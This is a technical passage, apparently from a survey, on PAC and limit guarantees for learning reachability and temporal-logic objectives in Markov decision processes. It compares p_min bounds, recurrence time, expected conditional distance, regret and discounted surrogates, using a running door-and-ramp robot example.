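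| Second update, trap closed | 0 | 0.832 to 0.968 | 0.776 to 1 | 0.832 to 1 |
| Third update, loop removed | 0 | 0.832 to 0.968 | | 0.832 to 0.968 |

The first update raises the lower bound for the start state, but the upper bounds cannot change. The trap's upper bound is 1 because staying there leads to a state whose upper bound is 1.

To lower U(trap), the learner has to rule out an exit from the trap. If there were an exit, its probability would be at least 0.01, so the chance of missing it in n tries would be at most 0.99^n, which falls below 0.0001 at n = 917. The learner has waited in the trap 1,000 times, so it treats the trap as having no exit and sets U(trap) to 0. The second update then lowers the ramp's upper bound to 0.832 + 0.136 = 0.968.

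The start's upper bound is still 1 because of the door. The door's upper bound is 0.932 · U(start) + 0.068, which is 1 as long as U(start) is 1. This is the same circularity that end components cause in ordinary value iteration, and more pushes would not remove it.

The start and the door form an end component, and 1,000 pushes without an exit pass the same test that the trap passed. The learner can therefore conclude that pushing gains nothing and remove the door. The start's upper bound then drops to the ramp's, 0.968, and the final interval contains the true value, 0.9.

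The states of a larger end component all have the same value, so Palasamudram and colleagues collapse them into one state that keeps only the actions leading out. Ashok and colleagues keep the states separate and lower each state's upper bound to that of the best action leading out, which has the same effect in an MDP. Every action the agent uses to stay inside must pass the test. If a run visits some part of the set only once in 1,000 steps, 917 tries there take almost a million steps.

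In their proof, Ashok and colleagues do not set aside a separate risk for missed exits. They argue that a missed exit would also make some lower estimate too high, an error the learner has already allowed for. This requires p_min to be larger than c times the number of next states. But after just enough tries to pass the test, c is about √(p_min/2), or 0.071 for p_min = 0.01, so the inequality fails. Setting aside an equal risk for missed exits, as in the example, repairs the argument. This halves ρ, which raises the required number of tries only from 848 to 917.

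### How many samples the algorithm needs

Ashok and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any precision if it tries each relevant action at least

32 · ln(2/ρ) · |S|² · r² / (epsilon² · p_min^(2·|S|·r))

times, with a slightly larger c. Here r is a number of steps within which the best policy comes within epsilon/4 of its eventual value. For a door with u = 0.02 and v = 0, p_min = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.1, r is 183 and the formula gives more than 10^2,200 tries. They offer it only as proof that some number is enough. The 3 billion tries from Chatterjee's theorem cover the same robot, so most of the excess comes from the method of proof.

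In practice, the algorithm stops as soon as its bounds are close. Ashok and colleagues ran it for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, some of them two-player games. In one version, the algorithm was given only a lower bound on p_min. In the other, it was also given the number of possible next states for each action, so it could determine the support once it had observed them all. The table shows the final gap between the bounds for some of the models.

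| Model | States | True value | Gap with p_min only | Gap with number of next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 670 | about 0 | 0.059 | 0.00007 |
| Randomised consensus | 272 | 0.108 | 0.171 | 0.009 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 1 | 0.867 | 0 |
| Rabin's mutual exclusion | 27,766 | 1 | 0.026 | 0 |
| FireWire | 83,153 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.006 |

With p_min alone, the gap between the upper and lower bounds fell below 0.1 on 6 of the 16 problems and stayed at 1 on 5. When the number of next states was also known, the gap fell below 0.1 on 14 problems within six minutes. This extra knowledge helped less on a 41-state Markov chain with value 0.7, where the bounds were still 0.109 and 0.987 after 30 minutes.

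The door with u = 0.02 and v = 0 shows why the two versions differ. If the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, the version with p_min alone has a lower estimate of u − c for getting through and leaves 2c unassigned. Every push counts this 2c as a possible failure, so the door's lower bound converges to

(u − c)/(u + c).

With ρ = 0.0001, the lower bound is only 0.49 after 100,000 pushes and takes about 17.5 million pushes to reach 0.95. A learner that knows the door leads only to the target or back to the start can divide the unassigned probability between those two states. Its lower bound becomes 1 as soon as the lower estimate of u is positive, which takes about 11,500 pushes.

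A learner that knows only p_min can close most of this gap by learning the support first. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to allocate part of the accepted risk to this step. The learner waits until the lower estimates for an action add up to at least 1 − p_min, which rules out any other transition. For the door, this takes about 184,000 pushes with the estimates used here. The test for missed exits needs only 917 tries, after which the learner has very probably seen every possible next state.

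### Tighter estimates and a flaw in repeated testing

Many of the samples still required are due to Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same c for rare and common transitions. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends Clopper–Pearson intervals, among others. With these, the lower estimate of u is positive as soon as the door has opened once. The paper also avoids unnecessary estimates. An action with two possible next states needs only one, since the other probability follows from it, and actions that stay inside an end component need none. In the paper's experiments, such changes reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

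Kueffner and colleagues found a more serious problem in most of the work that followed the 2019 paper. A learner that collects data until its 95% intervals are narrow enough does not have 95% confidence when it stops. Each interval is reliable at a sample size fixed in advance, but the learner decides when to stop by looking at the data. By the law of the iterated logarithm, if the learner keeps checking forever, the observed frequency will at some point be further from the truth than such an interval allows. The affected work they list includes that of Suilen and co-authors on robust anytime learning. They could not find a case where the programs based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail, because the inequality is so conservative.

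Ashok and colleagues avoid the problem by halving the accepted risk in each round, although Kueffner and colleagues report that the original code did not do this correctly. But halving can keep c from shrinking to 0. In the 2019 experiments, every batch had 10,000 runs. If each run tries an action once, ln(1/ρ) and N both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so c levels off at √(ln 2/20,000) ≈ 0.0059. A transition less likely than this would usually keep a lower estimate of 0, however long the algorithm ran. Using larger batches or reducing the risk more slowly solves this.

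Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with the chosen confidence, so the learner can check its bounds after every sample. Their best method directly bounds the average value of the next state, the only quantity used in an update, without estimating individual probabilities. In tests with a known support, this method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while a corrected version of the 2019 algorithm needed 50 times as many.

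### If the assumed bound is wrong

Suppose the learner assumes that p_min is at least 0.01, but the true door has u = 0.001 and v = 0. The door has a 40% chance of staying shut for 917 pushes. If it does, the learner declares that the loop has no exit, takes the ramp and reports an upper bound below 1, although the true value is 1. As in the earlier example of a missed transition, its probability of reaching the goal is then 0.1 below the optimum.

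For each assumed p_min, the table gives the number of tries the test requires and the chance that it misses a door that does open. The accepted risk ρ is 0.01 times the assumed p_min, which keeps the total risk at 6%.

| Assumed p_min | Tries of each action | Chance of missing u = 0.001 | Chance of missing u = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 94% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 917 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 11,508 | 0.001% | 32% |
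| 0.0001 | 138,149 | almost 0 | 0.0001% |

An assumed bound that is too large can be hard to notice, because a door that has not opened yet looks the same as a broken one. The evidence comes only if the rare transition occurs. If the door opens once in 1,000 pushes, the assumption is in serious doubt, since a door with u of at least 0.01 would open at most once with a probability of at most 0.0005. An action with more than 1/p_min different next states also disproves the assumption. But a learner that has removed the door from its model no longer pushes it, so it should still use a few runs to try actions that it has ruled out. If one of these runs leaves a set that the learner had classified as closed, it reveals the error.

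The guarantee still holds if the assumed bound is too small, but the number of tries required grows slightly faster than 1/p_min. With an assumed p_min of one millionth, the test requires 18 million tries of each action. A sign of this problem is that the upper bound stays at 1 while the lower bound settles. The learner may not finish its first batch, because a run that falls into a trap has to continue until the trap passes the test. In the experiments with p_min alone, the first batch was unfinished after 30 minutes on four of the problems.

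### Where a bound might come from

The most defensible bounds come from knowledge of how a system works. Ashok and colleagues point out that the rates of chemical reactions usually have known bounds, and that for a model written in PRISM's input language, one can read a bound from the description without constructing all the states. Similarly, if a protocol picks one of 1,000 addresses uniformly at random, each choice has probability 0.001. However, some bounds are certain but too small to be useful. If a simulator uses one 32-bit random number per step, every possible transition has probability at least 2^(−32), but a test based on this bound would require trying each action more than 100 billion times.

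For physical failures, a lower bound is harder to justify. Kueffner and colleagues consider knowing p_min a slightly weaker assumption than knowing the support, because p_min is a single number rather than a fact about every action. But they quote the opposite view, that when uncertain error rates govern a system, it is easier to know which errors can occur than how rare they are. A learner that knows the support does not need p_min. Its bounds are still correct with the chosen confidence, and it can stop when they are close together, but nobody can calculate in advance how long this will take.

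The data cannot supply the bound p_min, because the smallest frequency among the observed transitions leaves out every transition that has not occurred yet, and the bound has to cover those.

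## Learning without a known lower bound

Without a justified lower bound on p_min, a learning algorithm can take a limit on time as input instead. Alternatively, it can guarantee only that its answer will eventually be correct, with no way to detect when it has enough data.

### Expected conditional distance

Svoboda and colleagues limit the time to the target. For a run that reaches the target, count the steps until its first visit. For a run that never does, count 0. The expected conditional distance of a policy is the average of this count over all runs. Despite its name, it is not the average length of the successful runs. It is that average multiplied by the policy's value. For "always door" it is

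u/(u + v)².

The stochastic shortest path, an older measure than the expected conditional distance, counts a run that never reaches the target as infinitely long. The two measures agree if the policy is certain to reach the target. Otherwise the stochastic shortest path is infinite, while the expected conditional distance can still be small.

| u | v | Value | Average pushes in successful runs | Expected conditional distance | Stochastic shortest path |
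|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.667 | 33.3 | 22.2 | infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | infinite |

The user supplies a limit ℓ, and the learner looks for the best policy among those whose expected conditional distance is at most ℓ. By Markov's inequality, such a policy reaches the target after step 4ℓ/epsilon with probability at most epsilon/4, so the learner can ignore later steps. For ℓ = 1,000 and epsilon = 0.1, the cutoff is step 40,000.

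The learner builds its model by exploring one state at a time. It looks for an unexplored state that some policy reaches in the model within 6ℓ/epsilon steps with probability at least epsilon/(7n), where n is the number of states. It then returns to that state repeatedly until it has tried every action there n⁴ℓ²/epsilon⁴ times, up to constants and logarithms. When no such state is left, it plans in the model.

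No policy within the limit can have a probability of epsilon/3 or more of leaving the explored states and then reaching the target. Suppose one did. Those runs would take at most 3ℓ/epsilon steps on average, so at least half of them would finish within 6ℓ/epsilon steps. The policy would then leave the explored states within that time with probability at least epsilon/6, or at least epsilon/7 in the slightly inaccurate model. At least one unexplored state would therefore be reached with probability at least epsilon/(7n), and the learner would already have explored it.

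With accepted risk β, the expected number of samples is at most proportional to

n⁶ · |A| · ℓ³/epsilon⁶ · log(n²|A|/β) · log(n|A|ℓ/(epsilon·β)).

The bound contains no transition probabilities and is polynomial in all the other parameters. For the robot with ℓ = 1,000 and epsilon = 0.1, it is still more than 10^18, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Svoboda and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

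Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. Their lower bound uses a robot that needs ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a junction, where one action leads to the target and the other to a trap. Until the robot gets there, the learner can only guess which action is right. If the robot always had a probability above 1 − 2β of arriving within the next (1 − 2β)(ℓ − 2) steps, its average time would be at most ℓ − 2, which is too short. So with probability at least 2β the learner is still guessing after that many steps, and in half of these cases at least half of its guesses are wrong. With probability at least β, it therefore outputs at least

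(1 − 2β)(ℓ − 2)/2

policies that are not epsilon-optimal, for any epsilon below 1/2. For β = 0.05 and ℓ = 1,000,000, that is about 450,000 policies. Svoboda and colleagues add that the bound holds even if the learner knows the structure of the MDP. Their structure records which states are connected but not by which action. The support as defined here would reveal the right action at once.

### Can a user choose the limit?

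Svoboda and colleagues argue that a user can pick ℓ without knowing anything about the environment, because ℓ reflects the user's wish to reach the target within about ℓ steps or not at all. This is reasonable for a robot with a limited battery. A poor choice of ℓ also does less harm than a wrong bound on p_min. The guarantee may be false if the assumed p_min is too large, whereas with too small an ℓ it is still true but compares the policy only with others that respect the step limit.

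Suppose the door has u = 0.001 and v = 0, the ramp succeeds with probability 0.9, and the user chooses ℓ = 100. The best policy within the limit pushes about 115 times and then takes the ramp. Its value is 0.911, although "always door" has value 1. The guarantee holds, but the user never learns that the policy is 0.089 below the optimum.

To get a guarantee for the original goal, the user must choose an ℓ that is at least the expected conditional distance of some optimal policy, which is 1,000 here. This requires knowledge of the MDP. A small ℓ can be insufficient even when p_min is moderate. For example, the robot that has to climb ten stairs in a row needs about 11 billion attempts on average if it succeeds on each stair with probability 0.1.

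The limit also only loosely describes what a user with a deadline wants. In the last row of the table, successful runs take 100 pushes on average, yet the policy satisfies a limit of 1 because it almost always fails. A robot can even halve its expected conditional distance by tossing a coin at the start and giving up if it lands heads. A user who cares about time might do better to state a deadline directly.

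### Recurrence time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, uses a parameter called the epsilon-recurrence time, which works for all of linear temporal logic. A set of states is closed under a policy if a run can never leave it and can get from any state in it to any other. The epsilon-recurrence time of a memoryless policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − epsilon, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set twice. By then the run has usually visited every state that it will visit infinitely often. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest recurrence time of any of its memoryless deterministic policies.

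For epsilon = 0.05, "always door" has a recurrence time of about 3,000 steps if u = 0.001 and v = 0. If the door never moves, the recurrence time is one step, because the start is then a closed set and one failed push returns the robot to it. A learner that knows T is at most 3,000 can therefore rule out doors that move much more rarely than once in 1,000 pushes, but not doors that never move. The measure also covers the robot that leaves its hall for the charger once in a billion steps, which has a recurrence time of billions of steps even though it settles at once.

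The algorithm calls a state-action pair known once it has tried the pair k times. In its model, known pairs have their observed transition frequencies, and every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the goal is met. The algorithm computes an optimal policy in this model, follows it for T steps from the initial state, updates the model and repeats. Because reaching the imaginary state counts as meeting the goal, the policy tends to choose pairs that have been tried fewer than k times. The algorithm stops when its policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

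Perez and colleagues prove that the final policy is within 6·epsilon of optimal with probability at least 1 − β if

k ≥ ln(2·|S|·|A|/β) · |S|²·T² / (2·epsilon²).

This keeps the error in each known probability below epsilon/(|S|·T). The model may lack a rarer transition, but a run of T steps is unlikely to use it. If the missing transition changed the long-run behavior, the recurrence time would be longer than T.

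Coming within 0.1 of optimal for the door with u = 0.001 and v = 0 requires an epsilon of 1/60, which makes T about 4,100 and, for β = 0.1, k about 1.3 trillion. In one experiment, a robot had to keep visiting two cells of a grid and avoid a trap. With 12 states, four actions and T = 19, the formula gives a k of about 71 million. The program took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal policy. In a second experiment, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

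A lower bound on p_min implies only a loose upper bound on T. With three states, p_min = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.05, the implied bound is 22 million steps, while the slowest possible door needs about 300. T can be small even when p_min is tiny, as long as the rare transitions do not delay any policy.

Because T is a maximum over policies, one useless action can make it very large. If the robot can reach the target with certainty in one step but can also push at a hatch that opens once in a billion tries, T is in the billions, while the expected conditional distance is 1. T is also a property of the MDP, so a user cannot simply choose it, and the proof gives no guarantee if the supplied T is too small.

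### From temporal logic to average rewards

Alur and colleagues proved that no translation of temporal-logic goals into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies in every MDP. They left open whether a translation into long-run average rewards could do so, and whether any algorithm can learn an optimal policy for temporal-logic goals in the limit. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that both are possible.

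For reachability, the translation gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the target. A run then has a long-run average of 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it does not, so the expected average equals the policy's value.

Other goals need rewards that depend on the past. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise drive round a loop forever. If each transition has a fixed reward, a car that makes the visit gets the same average reward as one that never does, because both end up driving the same loop forever. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the run and outputs rewards that depend on the automaton's state.

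If the support is known, the machine selects accepting end components in which each state has exactly one action. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the run follows the selected actions inside one of them. If the run deviates, the machine gives no reward from then on. Rewarding the agent for staying in any accepting end component would not work, because the agent could circle in a part that never satisfies the goal.

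If the support is unknown, the machine records every transition that has occurred and treats these as the support. When a new transition occurs, the machine makes its selection again and the agent gets another chance to earn rewards. Any action that a run takes infinitely often eventually reveals all its possible outcomes, with probability 1. A run that earns an average of 1 therefore almost surely satisfies the goal. Conversely, for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's probability of success. A policy that is nearly optimal for the rewards is therefore nearly optimal for the goal. The machine's size is exponential, because it has a state for every possible set of observed transitions.

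The translation does not make the goal less sensitive, since average rewards have no PAC guarantee either. To learn in the limit, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, a standard PAC algorithm learns a policy for the discount factor 1 − 1/k, with a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². If a memoryless deterministic policy has a lower average reward than the best one, its loss in total discounted reward grows roughly in proportion to k and eventually exceeds the shrinking tolerance. Since there are finitely many such policies, after some round this holds for all of them. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many rounds fail and every policy learned from some round on is optimal.

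Suppose a door has u = 0.001 and v = 0, and a ramp has value 0.9. In the discounted problem, the ramp is better until round 8,991, when the two tie. Every successful round after that outputs "always door". With u = 0.0001, the switch takes about ten times as many rounds.

### Guessing the bound in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues reach the same kind of guarantee for reachability without rewards. They object that discount factors give little information about when optimal policies emerge. They also describe the earlier result by Le and colleagues as convergence in value only, but that theorem already guarantees optimal policies from some finite round on. The staged algorithm adds a description, in terms of the MDP itself, of when that round occurs.

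In stage k, the algorithm sets its guess for p_min, its tolerance epsilon and its accepted risk all to 1/2^k. It then does the following:

1. Simulate N_k runs. At each step, choose an action at random with a fixed probability, and otherwise choose one that looked best in the previous stage.
2. Add the new counts to those from earlier stages.
3. Compute upper and lower bounds on the values by bounded value iteration, as if p_min were at least 1/2^k. Start the bounds afresh, so that a mistake from an earlier stage does not persist.
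4. Output a memoryless deterministic policy that is optimal according to these bounds.

Once 1/2^k is no larger than the true p_min, the guess is a valid lower bound. If N_k is large enough, the policy is then 1/2^k-optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. The tolerance eventually falls below the gap between the best and next-best policy values, and from then on every successful stage outputs an optimal policy. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

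The table shows when each condition first holds for the robot, whose ramp has value 0.9.

| True door | p_min | Gap | Guess is valid from stage | Tolerance is below the gap from stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.02, v = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.233 | 7 | 3 |
| u = 0.02, v = 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.0009 | 9 | 11 |
| u = 0.001, v = 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.067 | 13 | 4 |
| u = 0.0001, v = 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 14 | 4 |

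The guarantee holds from the later of the two stages. For the door with u = 0.02 and v = 0.01, this is stage 7, and the probability that at least one policy from then on is suboptimal is at most 1/64. The gap determines this stage only for the second door, which is slightly better than the ramp.

The proof requires very large values of N_k because it relies on the formula of Ashok and colleagues, which contains the number of steps the best policy needs to come close to its eventual value. If the learner bounds that number using only its guess for p_min, the formula gives an N_k with more than 160 million digits for the robot in stage 7. By Chatterjee's theorem, fewer than a trillion tries of each action would be enough.

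Palasamudram and colleagues therefore let N_k grow only with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. They also replaced the test for stuck runs with a rule of thumb. They ran this version ten times on each of nine standard models, with a limit of 36 hours on one processor core.

| Model | States | Share of states seen | Best value | Value of learned policy | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples until then |
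|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 272 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 397,467 |
| CSMA (network protocol) | 1,038 | 93.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569 million |
| FireWire | 623 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 million |
| Israeli–Jalfon, 3 processes | 7 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Israeli–Jalfon, 10 processes | 1,023 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 10 million |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46.0% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 35,487 |
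| Rabin's mutual exclusion | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11,732 |

The policies settled early, usually in stage 2, where the tolerance is still 0.25. On Rabin's protocol, the learner needed to explore only a small part of the model. Zeroconf does not test the method, because its best value is 0, which makes every policy optimal. The runs used far fewer simulations than the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover any of them, but they are evidence that the approach works on ordinary models, in which good policies do not depend on very rare transitions.

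### The learner never knows that the last change has come

Palasamudram and colleagues could tell when a policy had settled because they knew the best value. The learner does not know this value, and it never finds out that it has reached the stage after which all its policies are optimal. Close bounds do not show that it has, because they are valid only if the current guess for p_min is valid.

No algorithm can remove this limitation. Suppose a learner always eventually announces that its policy is optimal. If the door never moves and the ramp has value 0.9, the learner must announce a policy that takes the ramp to be correct. For some N, it does so within N samples with probability at least 0.9. Now suppose the door instead has v = 0 and a u so small that N pushes leave it shut with probability at least 0.99. The learner still makes the same announcement with probability at least 0.89,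 but the announcement is wrong because the best value is now 1. A guarantee in the limit therefore gives no assurance to someone who has to stop and deploy a policy, however long the learner has run.

### Regret

A robot that learns while it works also needs to perform well along the way. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure this by regret. If V is the best achievable value and V_k the value of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

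R(K) = Σ (V − V_k), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Their theorem states that, with a confidence the user chooses, R(K) grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret R(K)/K then tends to zero. The user can stop when the bound on this average is small enough, which guarantees that the policies used so far are good on average over the episodes. But the algorithm takes a lower bound on p_min as an input, so a learner without that lower bound cannot use this stopping rule.

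In each episode, the learner finds the most favourable model consistent with its data and follows that model's optimal policy. If the robot falls into a trap, the learner returns it to the start. The episode ends when the robot reaches the target or the deadline passes. The learner sets the deadline so that, in the favourable model, the robot would miss it with probability at most 1/√k. The proof shows that few episodes reach their deadline, and counts each as a regret of 1. In the other episodes, a policy that does worse than predicted produces data that correct the model. For general temporal-logic goals, the learner first uses p_min to find the support, then treats the problem as one of reaching good end components while avoiding bad ones.

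Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the guarantee still allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. For example, a learner that used a worthless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would still have an average regret that tends to zero. The bound on the average regret also has large constants. For three states, two actions, p_min = 0.01 and 90% confidence, it falls to 0.1 only after about 6·10^16 episodes. In experiments on a grid, Majumdar and colleagues report that their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

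The theorem appears to need a further condition, because an optimistic learner can assume transitions that do not exist. Suppose the door never opens in the true MDP and the ramp has value 0.9. However often the door stays shut, the most favourable model still gives it a tiny probability of opening, so "always door" has value 1 in that model. Once the learner has tried the ramp often enough to know that it sometimes fails, it chooses the door in every later episode, and its regret grows by 0.9 each time. The proof assumes that reaching the target takes no longer in the favourable model than in the true MDP, which is false here. Since the learner has a bound on p_min, it could first find which transitions have positive probability, exclude all others from its models and remove useless loops such as this one. The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues for reaching a target does not include these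 steps.

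## Replacing the goal with a discounted or time-limited one

A learning algorithm with no prior information about the transition probabilities can still have a PAC guarantee if it uses an easier surrogate goal, which either gives less credit for later success or sets a time limit. Moderately accurate estimates of the probabilities are then enough. However, the guarantee covers only the surrogate, and the best policy for the surrogate may be poor at reaching the target.

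### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues proposed geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), which has the same operators as LTL, except that each operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. "Eventually target" then means that the robot reaches the target before the operator expires, and "always good" means that the state stays good until the operator expires.

In their example of staying in a good state, let p be the probability that an action keeps the agent there, and let mu be the probability that the operator continues for another step. With probability 1 − mu the operator expires and the agent has succeeded. Otherwise the agent acts, and it either stays in the good state with probability p or fails. The probability of success x therefore satisfies x = (1 − mu) + mu·p·x, which gives

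x = (1 − mu)/(1 − mu·p).

(The paper prints slightly different expressions, but this one follows from the construction it describes.)

Under the ordinary goal, the value drops from 1 to 0 as soon as p falls below 1. With mu = 0.9 and p = 0.9999, it is still 0.9991. The slope of x in p is mu·(1 − mu)/(1 − mu·p)², which is largest at p = 1, where it equals

mu/(1 − mu).

For mu = 0.9 the slope is 9, so an error in p changes the value by at most nine times its size. The slope grows without limit as mu approaches 1. With mu = 0.9999, the same drop in p from 1 to 0.9999 halves the value.

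For "eventually target", a run that first reaches the target at step t succeeds with probability mu^t, so the goal is discounted reachability with gamma = mu.

GLTL also makes it easier to state a task without tuning rewards to the environment. Suppose an agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The other leaves the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal without touching one. The second action is better for every p below 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, a planner chooses the second action at p = 0.1 only if r is above 0.16. At p = 0.3 no penalty works, because the total penalty for staying in the bad state forever is too large compared with the penalty for a single visit. The GLTL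 formula gives the right choice for every p below 1, since it depends only on whether the agent has touched a bad state.

### Scores that fade with time

Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of GLTL formulas is unclear when operators are nested. They use discounted LTL, an existing logic that gives each run a score between 0 and 1. A run that reaches the target at step n scores λ^n, "not" subtracts a score from 1, and "and" takes the lower of two scores.

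These rules can give impossible tasks a positive score. For example, no run can both stay in the hall forever and eventually leave it, but with λ = 0.99, a robot that leaves after 69 steps scores about 0.5 on each part and therefore about 0.5 overall. The best policy has to count the steps, and the number of steps grows as λ approaches 1. If different operators have different discount factors, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. In one example, the agent waits in one state for a random time and must then stay in a second state for a time that depends on how long it waited.

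A nearly optimal policy needs only finite memory, and Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL has a PAC guarantee. If λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, anything after step

T = log(epsilon)/log(λ)

changes the score by at most epsilon. For λ = 0.99 and epsilon = 0.05, T is 299. The learner can therefore plan for T steps, but it has to remember all the labels it has seen, and the number of possible label sequences can at least double with every step. If all the discount factors are equal, a reward machine with finitely many states reproduces the score exactly, so standard methods for discounted rewards apply.

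### A general condition for learning

Both logics are learnable because the distant future has little effect on the score. Yang and colleagues prove that the same holds for every uniformly continuous objective, their formal term for one that "effectively terminates": for any tolerance, the first H steps of a run fix its score to within that tolerance, for some H. The proof converts such an objective into a problem with a deadline:

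1. Choose H for a tolerance of epsilon/3.
2. Replace the score of each run by that of a run with the same first H steps, followed by one arbitrary state and action repeated forever. No score changes by more than epsilon/3.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a separate state, and pay the new score as a reward at step H.
4. Apply an existing PAC algorithm for problems with a deadline, with a tolerance of epsilon/3.

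The learned policy is within epsilon of optimal for the original objective. Learning contributes at most epsilon/3 to the error, and replacing the scores contributes at most epsilon/3 for the learned policy and another epsilon/3 for the best one. H does not depend on the transition probabilities, so neither does the number of samples. However, that number can be enormous. With three states, two actions and H = 299, there are more than 10^232 possible histories. The simulation lemma gives a far smaller number of samples for discounted reachability, but with the general theorem a designer has to examine only the scoring rule, not the MDPs in which an agent will use it.

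Running the algorithm also requires calculating H, which Yang and colleagues show is possible if a program can compute the score of a run to any accuracy. They use this result to settle whether three objectives are learnable: simple reward machines with discounted rewards, Bozkurt and co-authors' scheme with two discount factors, and GLTL.

For GLTL, the rest of a run no longer matters once all operators expire at the same step. If their expiry probabilities are θ1, …, θk, this happens at each step with probability θ1·…·θk, so it is enough to choose

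H = log(epsilon)/log(1 − θ1·…·θk).

With expiry probabilities of 0.01 and epsilon = 0.05, H is about 300 for one operator, 30,000 for two and 3 million for three.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives a score of 0 to a single run, whose labels never settle into a repeating pattern, and 1 to every other run. The objective is not continuous at that run, but a memoryless policy in a finite MDP produces the run with probability 0. Every memoryless policy therefore has an expected score of 1, so a learner can output any of them. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature.

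### The price for the robot

Suppose the true door has u = 0.001 and v = 0, and the ramp succeeds with probability 0.9. "Always door" is the best policy, with value 1. The discounted scores are

ramp: 0.9·gamma,

door: gamma·u/(1 − gamma + gamma·u).

At gamma = 0.99, the ramp scores 0.89 and the door 0.09. A planner therefore chooses the ramp even with a perfect model, and the robot's probability of reaching the target is 0.1 lower than it could be. The door scores higher only if

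1 − gamma < u/(9·(1 − u)),

which for u = 0.001 means a gamma above about 0.99989. With a time limit instead of a discount, "always door" beats the ramp once 1 − 0.999^H exceeds 0.9, which takes about 2,300 steps. Both thresholds depend on u:

| u | Gamma must exceed | Time limit must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.988 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999989 | 23,025 |
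| 0.000001 | 0.99999989 | 2.3 million |

A policy that counts steps can do better under a time limit by pushing at the door until one step is left and then taking the ramp. With u = 0.001 and a limit of 100 steps, this policy reaches the target with probability 0.909. It again needs about 2,300 steps to come within 0.01 of the best value.

In general, the required gamma depends on how long a good policy takes. Let L be the expected conditional distance of an optimal policy, its average number of steps to the target with failed runs counted as 0. Since 1 − gamma^t is at most (1 − gamma)·t, discounting lowers this policy's score by at most (1 − gamma)·L. No policy's discounted score exceeds its probability of reaching the target. The policy with the best discounted score therefore falls short of the best possible value by at most

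(1 − gamma)·L.

For a time limit of H steps, Markov's inequality bounds the loss by L/H instead. The door with u = 0.001 and v = 0 has L = 1,000, so either gamma = 0.99995 or H = 20,000 guarantees a loss of at most 0.05. But L depends on u, so a planner who does not know u does not know L.

### A larger gamma brings the sensitivity back

Choosing a gamma very close to 1 to be safe makes the surrogate almost as sensitive as the original goal. For a model at total variation distance d from the true MDP, the simulation lemma bounds the planner's loss by 2d·gamma/(1 − gamma). Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.99989 makes this bound about 90 times larger. Keeping the same guarantee then requires a model about 90 times as accurate, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes roughly 8,000 times as many samples.

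The robot's choice shows that this is more than a weakness of the bound. With gamma = 0.99989, a planner chooses the door whenever the model has v = 0 and a u above about 0.001. This is right if the door really opens that often. If the true door never opens, an error of just over 0.001 is enough to make the robot push forever instead of taking a ramp that succeeds with probability 0.9. With gamma = 0.999989, an error of just over 0.0001 is enough. At gamma = 0.99, the model would have to give u a value above 0.083 to cause this mistake, but the planner would also ignore every real door that opens less often than that.

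Adding the loss from discounting to the loss from model error gives a bound on the total loss in the probability of reaching the target:

(1 − gamma)·L + 2d/(1 − gamma).

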